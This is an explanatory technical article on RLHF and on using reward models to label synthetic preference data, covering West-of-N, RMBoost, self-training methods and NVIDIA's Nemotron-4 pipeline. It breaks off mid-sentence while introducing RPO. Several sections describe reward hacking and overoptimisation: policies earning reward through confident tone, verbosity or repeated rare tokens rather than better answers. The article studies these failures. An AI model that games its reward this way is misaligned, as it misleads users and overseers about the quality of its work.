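# Labelling synthetic preference data with a reward model, and how this can lead to reward hacking

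## How a reward model learns from people and then takes their place

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on people's judgements of which answers are better. People compare a limited number of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. Since the reward model can score text that no person has read, developers also use it to label new comparisons, a practice called reward-model annotation. This produces a much larger training set for little money, but the labels repeat the reward model's mistakes.

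Lambert (2025), in the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. They collected human comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and optimised the language model against the reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied much the same recipe to a wide range of requests and produced InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Their labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

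### Collecting the comparisons

A labeller reads a prompt and two answers to it, and marks the better one. The two answers and the label make a preference pair. Some people write ideal answers instead, but this is slow and demanding work, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one. The label only compares the two answers, so the chosen one may still be wrong, but less wrong than the other.

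For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers of that kind on about 13,000 prompts. This produced the starting policy. A policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The contractors then ranked several of the models' answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six preference pairs, so ranking is an efficient way to collect them.

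People often disagree about which answer is better, even when they try hard. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room, but the labellers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Any figure for a reward model's accuracy should be compared with these rates.

Human comparisons are also expensive, and they go out of date. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as one of the smaller ones. The best comparisons are on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the policy now in training and not from another model or an older version. Every round of training changes the policy, so a team that wants fresh human comparisons has to keep buying them. Generating new answers, however, costs almost nothing. *Which Pairs to Compare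 for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) starts from this difference in cost, which is also the economic case for having a machine do the labelling.

### From comparisons to a score

To build a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that already wrote summaries and added a final layer that outputs a single number. That number is the score, $r(x,y)$, for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

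$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the gap is 0, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, and a 95% chance if it is 3.

Training adjusts the scores until the choices that people actually made look as likely as possible. Write $y^+$ for the answer the labeller chose and $y^-$ for the one they rejected. The training loss, which the procedure tries to make small, is

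$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the labelled pairs. Suppose the current scores put one answer 1 point above the other. If the labeller chose the higher-scoring answer, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the labeller chose the other, it adds 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past.

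The reward model gives each answer a single score. When labellers disagree about which of two answers is better, the model can only bring the two scores closer together; it cannot record that one group of people prefers the first answer and another group the second. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. The loss also involves only answers that appear in the comparisons. The reward model still outputs a score for a kind of text that no labeller ever compared, but no human choice has constrained that score.

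### Optimising the policy

The obvious next move is to train the policy for the highest score it can get. In practice developers hold it back. The usual objective, in the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets out, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

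Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the policy before this step. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy by averaging $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers the policy now generates. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The constant $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. An answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was under the reference copy has a log-ratio of about 3 nats, so with $\beta = 0.1$ it loses about 0.3 points of reward.

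Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering, and it keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

Three methods put all this to work, and they use the reward model quite differently.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the finished text, and PPO raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. It is called "proximal" because it limits how far any single update can shift the policy. Another network, the value function, predicts the expected score. Stiennon and colleagues started theirs from a copy of the reward model, so their reward model shaped both the scores and the initial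 predictions of those scores.

Best-of-n samples $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. This takes a lot of computation per answer but no training, and a developer can do it while the system is in use. When $n$ is two, the higher-scoring answer is more often than not the better one, but a sample of a thousand also includes the odd answer whose score is far too high by mistake, and that answer is the one kept.

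DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy straight from preference pairs, with no separate reinforcement learning step. It rests on a piece of algebra. The KL-penalised objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solve that for the score, and $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula only the gap between two scores counts, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

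$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training on the DPO loss makes chosen answers more likely and rejected answers less likely, relative to the reference copy. Sun and van der Schaar judge DPO more stable than PPO and easier to tune, though PPO can beat it after careful tuning. DPO needs labelled pairs, but its loss is the same whether a person or a machine supplied the labels, so a reward model can do the labelling.

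### Where the score stands in for a person

The reward model's judgement can replace a person's at three points in this process.

One way a reward model takes people's place is built into RLHF. It scores answers during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The policy wrote the answers and the reward model graded them. This substitution makes RLHF practical, because no team could pay people to grade every answer a policy writes during training.

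A reward model can also label the pairs that train the policy. A developer samples several answers to each prompt from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and picks a high-scoring answer as the chosen one and a low-scoring answer as the rejected one. DPO then trains the policy on these pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes two ways of scheduling this. A developer can use a judge, either a human annotator or a reward model, throughout training, which is expensive, or can generate one large batch of on-policy pairs beforehand and mix it with older data.

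Turning scores into pairs loses information, because each pair records only which answer scored higher. Suppose the score gap is 0.2 in one pair and 2.8 in another. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward model predicts a 55% preference for the higher-scoring answer in the first pair and 94% in the second. Plain DPO receives the same label for both, so a near-guess counts as much as a confident prediction unless the developer discards the close pairs.

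A reward model can also label pairs that train another reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) did this to simulate human labelling, because human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements needed. The paper used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained an imperfect copy, the proxy reward model, on its labels, and then optimised a policy against the proxy. Developers also use this method outside simulations, to expand a small set of human comparisons into a large one. The gold model is right by definition in a simulation, but in real training the older reward model only approximates human judgement, and the new model is trained on its errors as though they were human preferences.

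How easily a reward model's mistake can be found depends on how its judgement is used. During PPO, a wrong score feeds into the next update and may leave little trace unless somebody is reading samples. A wrong label in a dataset of pairs is stored in a file, so someone can look for it before training starts. If the label is used to train another reward model, the mistake is harder to trace, because it survives only as a slight bias in the new model's scores, which may be used to grade millions of answers.

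An LLM judge can also label pairs. It is a general language model, not specially trained for this task, that a developer prompts to choose the better of two answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to pick pairs for DPO, uses an LLM judge to label new answers from the policy during training. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which compares public DPO datasets, uses a reward model named FsfairX to score the chosen and rejected answers, and a prompted Llama model to add other labels, such as the type and difficulty of the task.

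Reward models and LLM judges go wrong for different reasons, though people often group them together as "AI feedback". A reward model's errors come largely from the comparisons it was trained on, which reflect what the labellers favoured and omit what they never saw, while an LLM judge's errors come from its general training and the wording of its instructions. A developer who finds that an LLM judge overrates flattery can at least try rewriting those instructions. A reward model of the kind described here has no instructions to rewrite, so the fix usually requires new data or a change to the training.

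### Random errors and systematic errors

How much harm do wrong labels do? It depends less on how many there are than on whether they lean the same way.

A reward model that picks the truly better answer 72% of the time, about as often as Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed with one another, will mislabel 28,000 of 100,000 new pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that every pair contains a confidently worded answer and a cautiously worded one, and that the wording is unrelated to quality, so each kind of answer is truly better in 50,000 pairs.

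If the errors are random, about 14,000 of them wrongly favour the confident answer and about 14,000 wrongly favour the cautious one, so they cancel out. The confident answer is labelled as better in roughly 50,000 of the 100,000 pairs, and the policy learns nothing about tone. The labels are still right about quality in 72% of pairs. That signal is weaker than perfect labels would give, but with 100,000 pairs, chance would move the 72% by only a tenth or two of a percentage point.

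If the reward model picks the confident answer in all 28,000 of its errors, it picks that answer in 78,000 pairs overall. Confidence then predicts the label 78% of the time, compared with 72% for true quality. A policy trained on these pairs will learn to sound confident more reliably than it learns to be right.

The reward model's accuracy is 72% in both cases, so a developer can't tell from accuracy which situation they are in. More labels from the same reward model don't help either, even though a larger dataset was the reason for using it. A million pairs would show the same 78% tilt, measured more exactly.

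Reward models tend to make systematic errors. Two people may disagree about the same pair, but a reward model will label it the same way each time, even when the label is wrong. Its errors depend on the text, so similar texts tend to produce similar errors. Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data as "low-noise and high-bias". Human data is low-bias only by comparison, and Lambert also lists several biases that come from people, including a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words, a liking for certain formatting, and a preference for answers that agree with them. A reward model can learn these biases from its labellers and apply them consistently. A preference for longer answers is another such bias, and reward-model labels can favour length strongly enough to make a policy long-winded.

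### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reward hacking happens when a policy gains reward through features that the reward model scores highly by mistake, rather than through better answers. The policy doesn't need any notion of cheating, because PPO raises the probability of whatever scored well. If a confident tone scores well, the policy's replies become more confident. Some hacks look almost reasonable, such as a wordy, self-assured reply that is no more helpful than a short one. Others are plainly broken, such as Lambert's example of policies that repeat rare tokens (word fragments) because a quirk of the reward model's training gave those tokens high scores.

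Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The term describes the course of a whole run, while reward hacking describes how the policy earns its score, so a policy can be hacking its reward well before overoptimisation sets in. Early on, its answers may become both more accurate and more boastful, and people may still prefer them overall. Once the easy improvements run out, more of any further reward has to come from the reward model's mistakes, and at some point the damage outweighs the gains. Stiennon and colleagues found that when they optimised hard enough, their reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton later measured this pattern in detail.

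Overoptimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. As Lambert explains, an overoptimised policy has become better at the task it was given, which was to get high scores from the reward model, and it may well score highly even on prompts it wasn't trained on. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which in its popular version holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

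Lambert calls overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. That seems right about the method but a little too strong for any particular run. A developer can set a high KL penalty or stop training before quality starts to fall. Either choice gives up any real improvement that further optimisation would have brought, and the developer has to know roughly where the decline begins.

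One way to detect reward hacking is to check the policy against a second reward model that isn't used in training it. Lambert reproduces an experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised the policy against one reward model and used the other only as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This check catches only mistakes that the two reward models don't share. If the labellers for both halves favoured confident answers, both reward models would learn that preference, and both scores would keep rising.

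## West-of-N: a reward model labels data to train its successor

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) applies self-training to reward models. In self-training, a teacher model learns from a small labelled dataset and then labels a larger unlabelled one, and a student model learns from both. The teacher's labels are called pseudo-labels. The technique goes back at least to 1965 and has worked well in computer vision and machine translation. It isn't obvious that a second reward model could learn anything from the first one's labels, because they repeat the first one's mistakes. *West-of-N* sets aside half of its human labels so that it can compare the pseudo-labels with the human labels they replace.

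### The procedure

The "West" in West-of-N is a blend of "worst" and "best". The main experiment used 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Both the policy and the reward models were versions of T5-XXL, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters.

1. Train the teacher on half of the human pairs. This teacher reads two answers side by side and outputs the probability that one beats the other. It doesn't score answers singly.
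2. Take the prompts from the other half, ignore their human labels, and sample 64 answers to each from the starting policy.
3. Run a knockout tournament. The teacher compares 32 random pairs, then compares winners with winners until one is left, and losers with losers until one is left. This takes 94 comparisons per prompt, where comparing every pair would take 2,016.
4. Keep the overall winner as the chosen answer and the overall loser as the rejected one, and throw away the other 62.
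5. Train the student on a 1:1 mix of human pairs and these new pairs. The student is an ordinary reward model that gives each answer a score, because reinforcement learning needs one.

### Results on Reddit summaries

Pace and colleagues compared four training sets. "Clear pairs" are the test pairs on which the human labellers were most confident. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the answer the student picked from 64 over a single answer from the starting policy.

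| Training data | Accuracy, all human pairs | Accuracy, clear pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human pairs | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| Plus random pairs, labelled by the teacher | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| Plus best answer against a random one | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Plus best answer against worst (West-of-N) | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

Labelling random pairs made the student slightly worse. Keeping only the best- and worst-scored answers improved every measure, and the student's picks lost to an ordinary answer 9.6% of the time instead of 14.8%. Pace and colleagues also trained a reward model on all the human pairs, and West-of-N helped about as much as the extra human labels, or more. Oddly, in the best-against-random row, accuracy fell while the win rate rose. Evidently a reward model can agree less often with people about old pairs of summaries and still get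 better at picking a good summary from the policy's own output.

Some of the accuracy gain may come from the teacher comparing two answers directly, which is easier than scoring each one alone. The teacher reached 72.5% accuracy on the human test pairs, which the student matched but did not exceed. Pace and colleagues found that West-of-N gained more with a teacher that compares answers than with one that scores them individually. The gains were also smaller on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the teacher was right only 66.9% of the time.

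Only models judged the selected summaries. The win rates in the table come from a separate preference model, a smaller T5 that Pace and colleagues trained on the test set's human comparisons. It agreed with human labels on other pairs only 71.3% of the time. The team also prompted GPT-4 to choose between summaries, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 is the more independent judge, because the preference model learned from the same project's labellers as the teacher did and may share their biases.

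### Cleaner labels and on-policy answers

Pace and colleagues credit the gains to two things, and they have separate evidence for each.

A larger pool of answers can improve label quality, because a teacher that can't distinguish the 30th best summary from the 35th may still distinguish the best from the worst. As the pool grew from 2 answers to 64, GPT-4 agreed with the teacher's labels increasingly often, and eventually more often than with the confident human labels. Discarding the pairs about which the teacher was least confident brought a further gain. This was surprising because Stiennon and colleagues had found that the same kind of filter made a reward model worse when applied to human pairs. Pace and colleagues suggest that a person's verdict on a close pair still carries information about human taste, whereas the teacher's is mostly a guess. Synthetic pairs are also easy to replace,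 unlike human ones.

The other is that the answers are on-policy. The summaries in the human dataset came largely from other models, and the policy being trained would almost never write them. West-of-N's summaries were orders of magnitude more probable under that policy, even at a pool size of 64. When Pace and colleagues dropped the least probable pairs, accuracy on the human test set rose less than with the confidence filter, but the student picked better answers from the policy's output.

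On-policy pairs can include answers other than the policy's likeliest ones, though. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* includes simulations with a known true reward, in which the policy strongly favoured some answers and the differences in reward were small. In these simulations, comparing the likeliest answers was ineffective, and choosing pairs for the information they would add gave much better policies.

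Pace and colleagues then repeated the process, using each student as the next teacher and drawing new answers from the policy after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the human test pairs fell, while the answers that the reward model selected kept improving. They attribute this to the reward model specialising in its own policy's output, which the human test pairs don't resemble. That is plausible, but accuracy on human pairs would also fall if the reward model were moving away from human preferences. Only new human labels on the new policy's answers, like those collected in iterated RLHF, could show which explanation is right.

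### The theorem

Pace and colleagues support the method with a short theorem. For a given prompt, write $P_\theta(a \succ b)$ for the teacher's probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$, and $P^*(a \succ b)$ for the true probability that a person would prefer $a$. Suppose the teacher is never off by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$|P_\theta(a \succ b) - P^*(a \succ b)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pair } (a,b)$$

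Then, as the pool size $n$ grows without limit, the label on the selected pair is correct with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$.

To prove it, call the selected pair $(\hat a, \hat b)$, and let $(a,b)$ be any other pair that the policy could write. Then

$$P^*(\hat a \succ \hat b) \;\ge\; P_\theta(\hat a \succ \hat b) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P_\theta(a \succ b) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P^*(a \succ b) - 2\varepsilon$$

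The first and last steps apply the error bound, once to each pair. The middle step holds because an unlimited pool eventually contains every answer the policy can produce, and the teacher selects the pair with the highest predicted preference probability. If people would unanimously prefer $a$ to $b$, the true probability for that pair is 1, and the right-hand side becomes $1 - 2\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, at least 90% of the labels are correct. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the guarantee is no better than a coin toss. The proof also assumes the policy can write a pair in which everyone would prefer the same response. If at most 90% of people would agree on any pair it can write, the guarantee drops to $0.9 - 2\varepsilon$.

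The condition on $\varepsilon$ is very strong because it covers the teacher's worst error on any pair, which a test accuracy of 72.5% doesn't measure. Suppose one odd phrase makes the teacher predict a 95% chance that a summary is preferred, when only 20% of people would prefer it. Then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.75, the bound is negative, and the theorem guarantees nothing, however good the teacher is on every other pair.

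A large pool also makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose the phrase appears in one summary in a thousand. A pool of 2 contains it 0.2% of the time, a pool of 64 about 6% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 about 63% of the time. A summary with the phrase will probably win the tournament, and the student will learn that the phrase is a mark of quality. The theorem needs a large $n$ so that the pool includes a pair with an obvious winner, but a large $n$ also makes it more likely that the selected pair includes an answer the teacher badly misjudges.

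Pace and colleagues raise this risk. They expected label quality to start declining at some point as the pool grew, but saw no sign of this up to $n = 64$. That is reassuring for pools of 64 samples from a policy that hadn't yet been through reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether quality declines in larger pools.

### Larger pools

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested larger pools of answers. It used a reward model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring of 5 to 200 answers, and trained four policies on the pairs with DPO. Quality did not improve steadily as the pool grew, and for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, Meta's open model, it fell.

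The problem with best-against-worst pairs came mostly from rejecting the lowest-scoring answer. Xiao and colleagues tried 21 combinations of chosen and rejected answers, and got the best results when the rejected answer scored about two standard deviations below the mean. For Llama, the best combination won 48.18% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a standard test of chatbot answers, after a correction for length. That was about 3 points more than best-against-worst. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the combinations they tracked but a weaker policy. The result shows that more extreme pairs stop being more useful somewhere past the range that Pace and colleagues tested, at least when the pairs train a policy directly. Since overfitting could explain this, it doesn't show that the larger pools were turning up the reward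 model's errors.

Even a perfect judge wouldn't remove the problem. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse a judge that always identifies the truly best and worst answers. In a simplified version, where the two come from separate pools and quality varies continuously, their formulas give an answer better than a fraction $u$ of the policy's output a learned score of

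$$(n-1)\,\log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

up to a constant. Take an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median. With $n = 2$ the gap between their scores is 2.2, which means a 90% chance of being preferred. With $n = 64$ it is 138, a certainty for all practical purposes. Wide gaps make the ranking easier to learn from few examples. But the best of 64 answers falls outside the top tenth only about once in 850 pools, so the data contain almost no comparisons between middling answers, and a policy in training writes plenty of those.

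Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend large pools when labels are scarce, and small ones when labels are easy to get and data is plentiful. Labels from a reward model are easy to get, so this advice favours small pools. Yet in the West-of-N experiments the smallest pool, two answers, was the one that did harm, because a real teacher makes mistakes on close pairs. A developer with a weak teacher needs extreme pairs to get the labels right, and needs another source for pairs that cover the middle of the range. Human pairs in the mix may supply some of them.

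### Other ways to make the pairs

Another way to reduce labelling errors is to choose the label before generating the answer. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) first have a language model write one answer. They then decide whether the second should be better or worse, and tell the model to rewrite the first accordingly. The instructions list specific qualities, such as coverage and accuracy for a summary. A model can usually leave out a key fact when asked, so fewer labels are wrong. However, the second answer is no longer one the policy would naturally write.

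Shen and colleagues also tested West-of-N and found little benefit. Adding its pairs to the human summarisation data changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.4 points across four reward models. On a question-answering dataset, it lowered accuracy for at least three of the four. RMBoost raised the accuracy of one of those reward models, a small Gemini, from 74.6% to 77.3% on summaries and from 63.7% to 68.0% on question answering. This wasn't a clean replication, because a larger model, PaLM 2-L, generated the synthetic data, so West-of-N may have lost its on-policy advantage. Accuracy on existing pairs is also the measure that shows that advantage least. Still, the original gain in accuracy looks less dependable than it did in the 2024 table. RMBoost has a bias of its own, since its preferred answers tend to be the longer ones.

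*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) creates synthetic preference pairs as embeddings instead of text. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces to represent an answer's content. Tao and colleagues train a small network, a variational autoencoder, to compress these embeddings to 16 numbers and rebuild them. They add a little random noise to a compressed chosen answer, rebuild it, and count the result as another chosen answer. They do the same for rejected answers. Their theorem guarantees that a new pair keeps most of the original quality gap, minus amounts that grow with the noise and the rebuilding error.

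The experiments started with 1,000 human pairs and expanded the set eightfold. When the new reward model picked the best of 16 answers on Anthropic's dialogue data, the average score of its picks rose from 1.43 to 2.20. Generating text and labelling it with an existing reward model reached 1.93, and generation took 18 times as long. The scores come from another reward model, Skywork, which stood in for human judgement. The method can't add new judgements, because every synthetic pair is an altered copy of a human pair and inherits its label, right or wrong. Nobody can check the synthetic pairs by reading them, because they contain no text.

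### Self-training since 2025

Much of the work since West-of-N uses generative reward models, which write out a verdict in words and often the reasons for it. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM-R²*, trained one on a million labelled pairs and then ran three rounds of self-training, with half a million unlabelled examples in each. They describe the spread of errors from noisy pseudo-labels as a main difficulty. To limit it, they have the model judge each pair several times, take the majority verdict, and drop any label below a confidence threshold. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, against 79.2% for a generative reward model trained on the same labelled data. The gain can't all be attributed to pseudo-labels, because a separate model also wrote explanations for every label, including the human ones.

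In the same study, some established reward models picked worse answers to a set of programming problems as the number of candidates grew. The self-trained model was much less prone to this.

In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Baidu tried to train a reward model without any human labels. Their model judges each pair eight times. They average those verdicts, add the average of the labels it gave the same pair in earlier rounds, and use the sign of the total as the new label. If the total is zero, the pair gets no label. Across five benchmarks, the method raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 for reinforcement learning on labelled data and 71.7 for a plain majority vote.

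Averaging verdicts reduces random errors, but a systematic error will probably recur in all eight verdicts, and in earlier rounds too. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes how training on such errors can make a model worse. It trained models on maths problems and treated each model's own most common answer as correct. At first the models improved about as fast as models trained on the true answers, but with longer training their performance could collapse. A small set of problems with true answers was enough to show when to stop training.

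*PerSPL* (2026), a method for reward models tailored to individual users, takes a similar precaution in every round. It replaces all the pseudo-labels, restarts the reward model from random weights, and calibrates the model's confidence only on human-labelled pairs. Restarting prevents errors from carrying over through the weights, though the new labels can still pass them on.

More pseudo-labels generally help at first. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which covers reward models for music, varied the number of pseudo-labels from 4,000 to 110,000 and found that accuracy on human preferences generally rose with more of them. Its rule of thumb is to use more than ten times as many pseudo-labels as human labels.

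### What the labels cost

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human-labelled pair costs about $1.30 and a synthetic pair one to two cents. They took the synthetic labels from an LLM judge and trained policies with DPO, so the study bears only indirectly on reward models. Labelling made up nearly all of the synthetic data's cost. Of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness dataset, $1,053 paid for the judge, which gave 32 verdicts on each pair.

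Synthetic data did much better than human data on small budgets, with most of the improvement coming from the first few hundred dollars. Performance then levelled off, and for one model it declined. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the plateau to the quality of the data, since one small model wrote all the answers and one judge labelled them. At $13,000, human data matched synthetic data on helpfulness for two of three models, but it never did on the Reddit summaries.

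Mixing synthetic and human data didn't help. On summaries, Llama 3.1 8B won 72% of comparisons with the best synthetic data, 59% with human data alone, and between 52% and 56% with mixtures. This is hard to reconcile with West-of-N, which depends on a mixture. The proportions don't explain the difference, because one of the helpfulness mixtures had about 1.3 synthetic pairs for each human one, close to the 1:1 that Pace and colleagues used. The source of the answers might explain it, since Pace and colleagues sampled theirs from the policy they were about to train, while Banerjee and colleagues took theirs from a different model.

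## NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B: reward-model labels at industrial scale

Saving a dollar or so per label matters far more to a company that needs hundreds of thousands of pairs than it does in an experiment. In June 2024 the chip maker NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B, a family of three open models with 340 billion parameters each: a base model, a chat model, and the reward model that had labelled much of the chat model's training data. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the pipeline in unusual detail.

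NVIDIA used only about 20,000 human annotations to turn the base model into the chat model. Half went into supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. NVIDIA trained the reward model on the other half, a dataset of people's judgements of answers called HelpSteer2. Over 98% of the data for this phase was synthetic. The training sets contained 800,000 coding examples, 200,000 general ones, and two sets of preference pairs, with 160,000 and 300,000 pairs, for a total of 1.46 million.

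There were therefore about 16 pairs in the first preference set, and 30 in the second, for each human comparison in HelpSteer2. The reward model didn't label every pair, so the ratios for the pairs it did label are a little lower. But everything it had learned about human preferences came from those 10,000 comparisons, and their number limits how far a policy can be optimized against the reward model and still improve.

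This reward model predicts five ratings for each answer (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and combines them in a weighted sum, instead of using the Bradley-Terry formula. NVIDIA found that this separated helpfulness from length better than training on pairwise rankings did.

### Prompts and answers

NVIDIA used Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open model from Mistral, to write most of the synthetic prompts. Mixtral listed broad topics and then subtopics. NVIDIA combined these with topics that people had collected, for a total of 3,000, and had Mixtral write questions and writing tasks about them. The first versions were usually too short, so NVIDIA had Mixtral add detail. NVIDIA also used 12,000 Python keywords and 17,000 mathematical ones to generate coding and maths problems. Some prompts included an instruction that a program can check, such as to write exactly three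 paragraphs.

NVIDIA mixed its synthetic prompts with real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The reward model gave Mixtral's answers to the real requests lower helpfulness scores on average than its answers to the synthetic prompts, which suggests the real requests were harder.

Several randomly chosen intermediate versions of the chat model then answered each prompt. To create more difficult pairs, NVIDIA sampled several answers from its best model so far. These models were similar to the policy being trained but not identical to it, so their answers had only part of the on-policy advantage that West-of-N relied on.

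The models that wrote the data improved from round to round. Mixtral's output helped to train an NVIDIA model that surpassed Mixtral, and that model wrote the next round's data. NVIDIA concluded that the teacher doesn't limit how good the student can become. That holds for the models that write answers, but it may not hold for the reward model that labels them. NVIDIA wanted synthetic pairs partly because its newer models wrote better answers than HelpSteer2 contained, so the reward model had to grade answers that were better than those it had learned from.

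### Three kinds of label

For prompts with checkable answers, NVIDIA labelled responses without relying on human or model judgement. It compared maths answers with the known solution and ran a small program to check whether responses followed formatting instructions. It then marked a correct response as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected.

Most prompts have no objectively correct answer. In the early rounds, NVIDIA had an LLM judge compare each pair of responses to these prompts twice, with the order swapped. NVIDIA kept the pair only if both verdicts matched, because judges can favour whichever response comes first. In later rounds, the reward model scored each response separately, and NVIDIA labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred.

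NVIDIA based the switch from an LLM judge to a reward model on RewardBench, a test made of answer pairs with an agreed winner. In its Chat-Hard category, where the two answers are difficult to tell apart, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the LLM judge 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The judge in that comparison was weak, though. In the same category, NVIDIA lists GPT-4o at 70% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 81%, and on easier chat pairs GPT-4o slightly beat the reward model. The comparison was a good reason to choose this reward model over that judge, but it isn't evidence that reward models are better labellers in general.

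The reward model also scored lowest of the six models tested on comparisons from older preference datasets, at 67.4% against 78.2% for the best. NVIDIA attributes this to not having trained the model on those datasets. That is probably right, but the low score also suggests that the labels reflected the preferences of HelpSteer2's annotators in particular.

Besides ranking answers, NVIDIA used the reward model to filter out low-scoring dialogues before supervised fine-tuning and to select DPO pairs whose chosen answer scored well. A bias in the reward model could therefore affect the chat model in several ways.

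### Training on the size of the gap

NVIDIA first trained with DPO on the 160,000 pairs. As the gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected answers widened, both became less likely, even when the chosen answer was good. Long training runs overfitted, and a gain on one benchmark usually came with a drop on another. NVIDIA added a term to the loss that rewards imitating the chosen answer, and then moved to its own method, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO).

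RPO uses the information that plain DPO throws away, namely how far apart the reward model scored the two answers. Write $b$ for that gap in reward, and $a$ for the gap that the policy's own probabilities imply:

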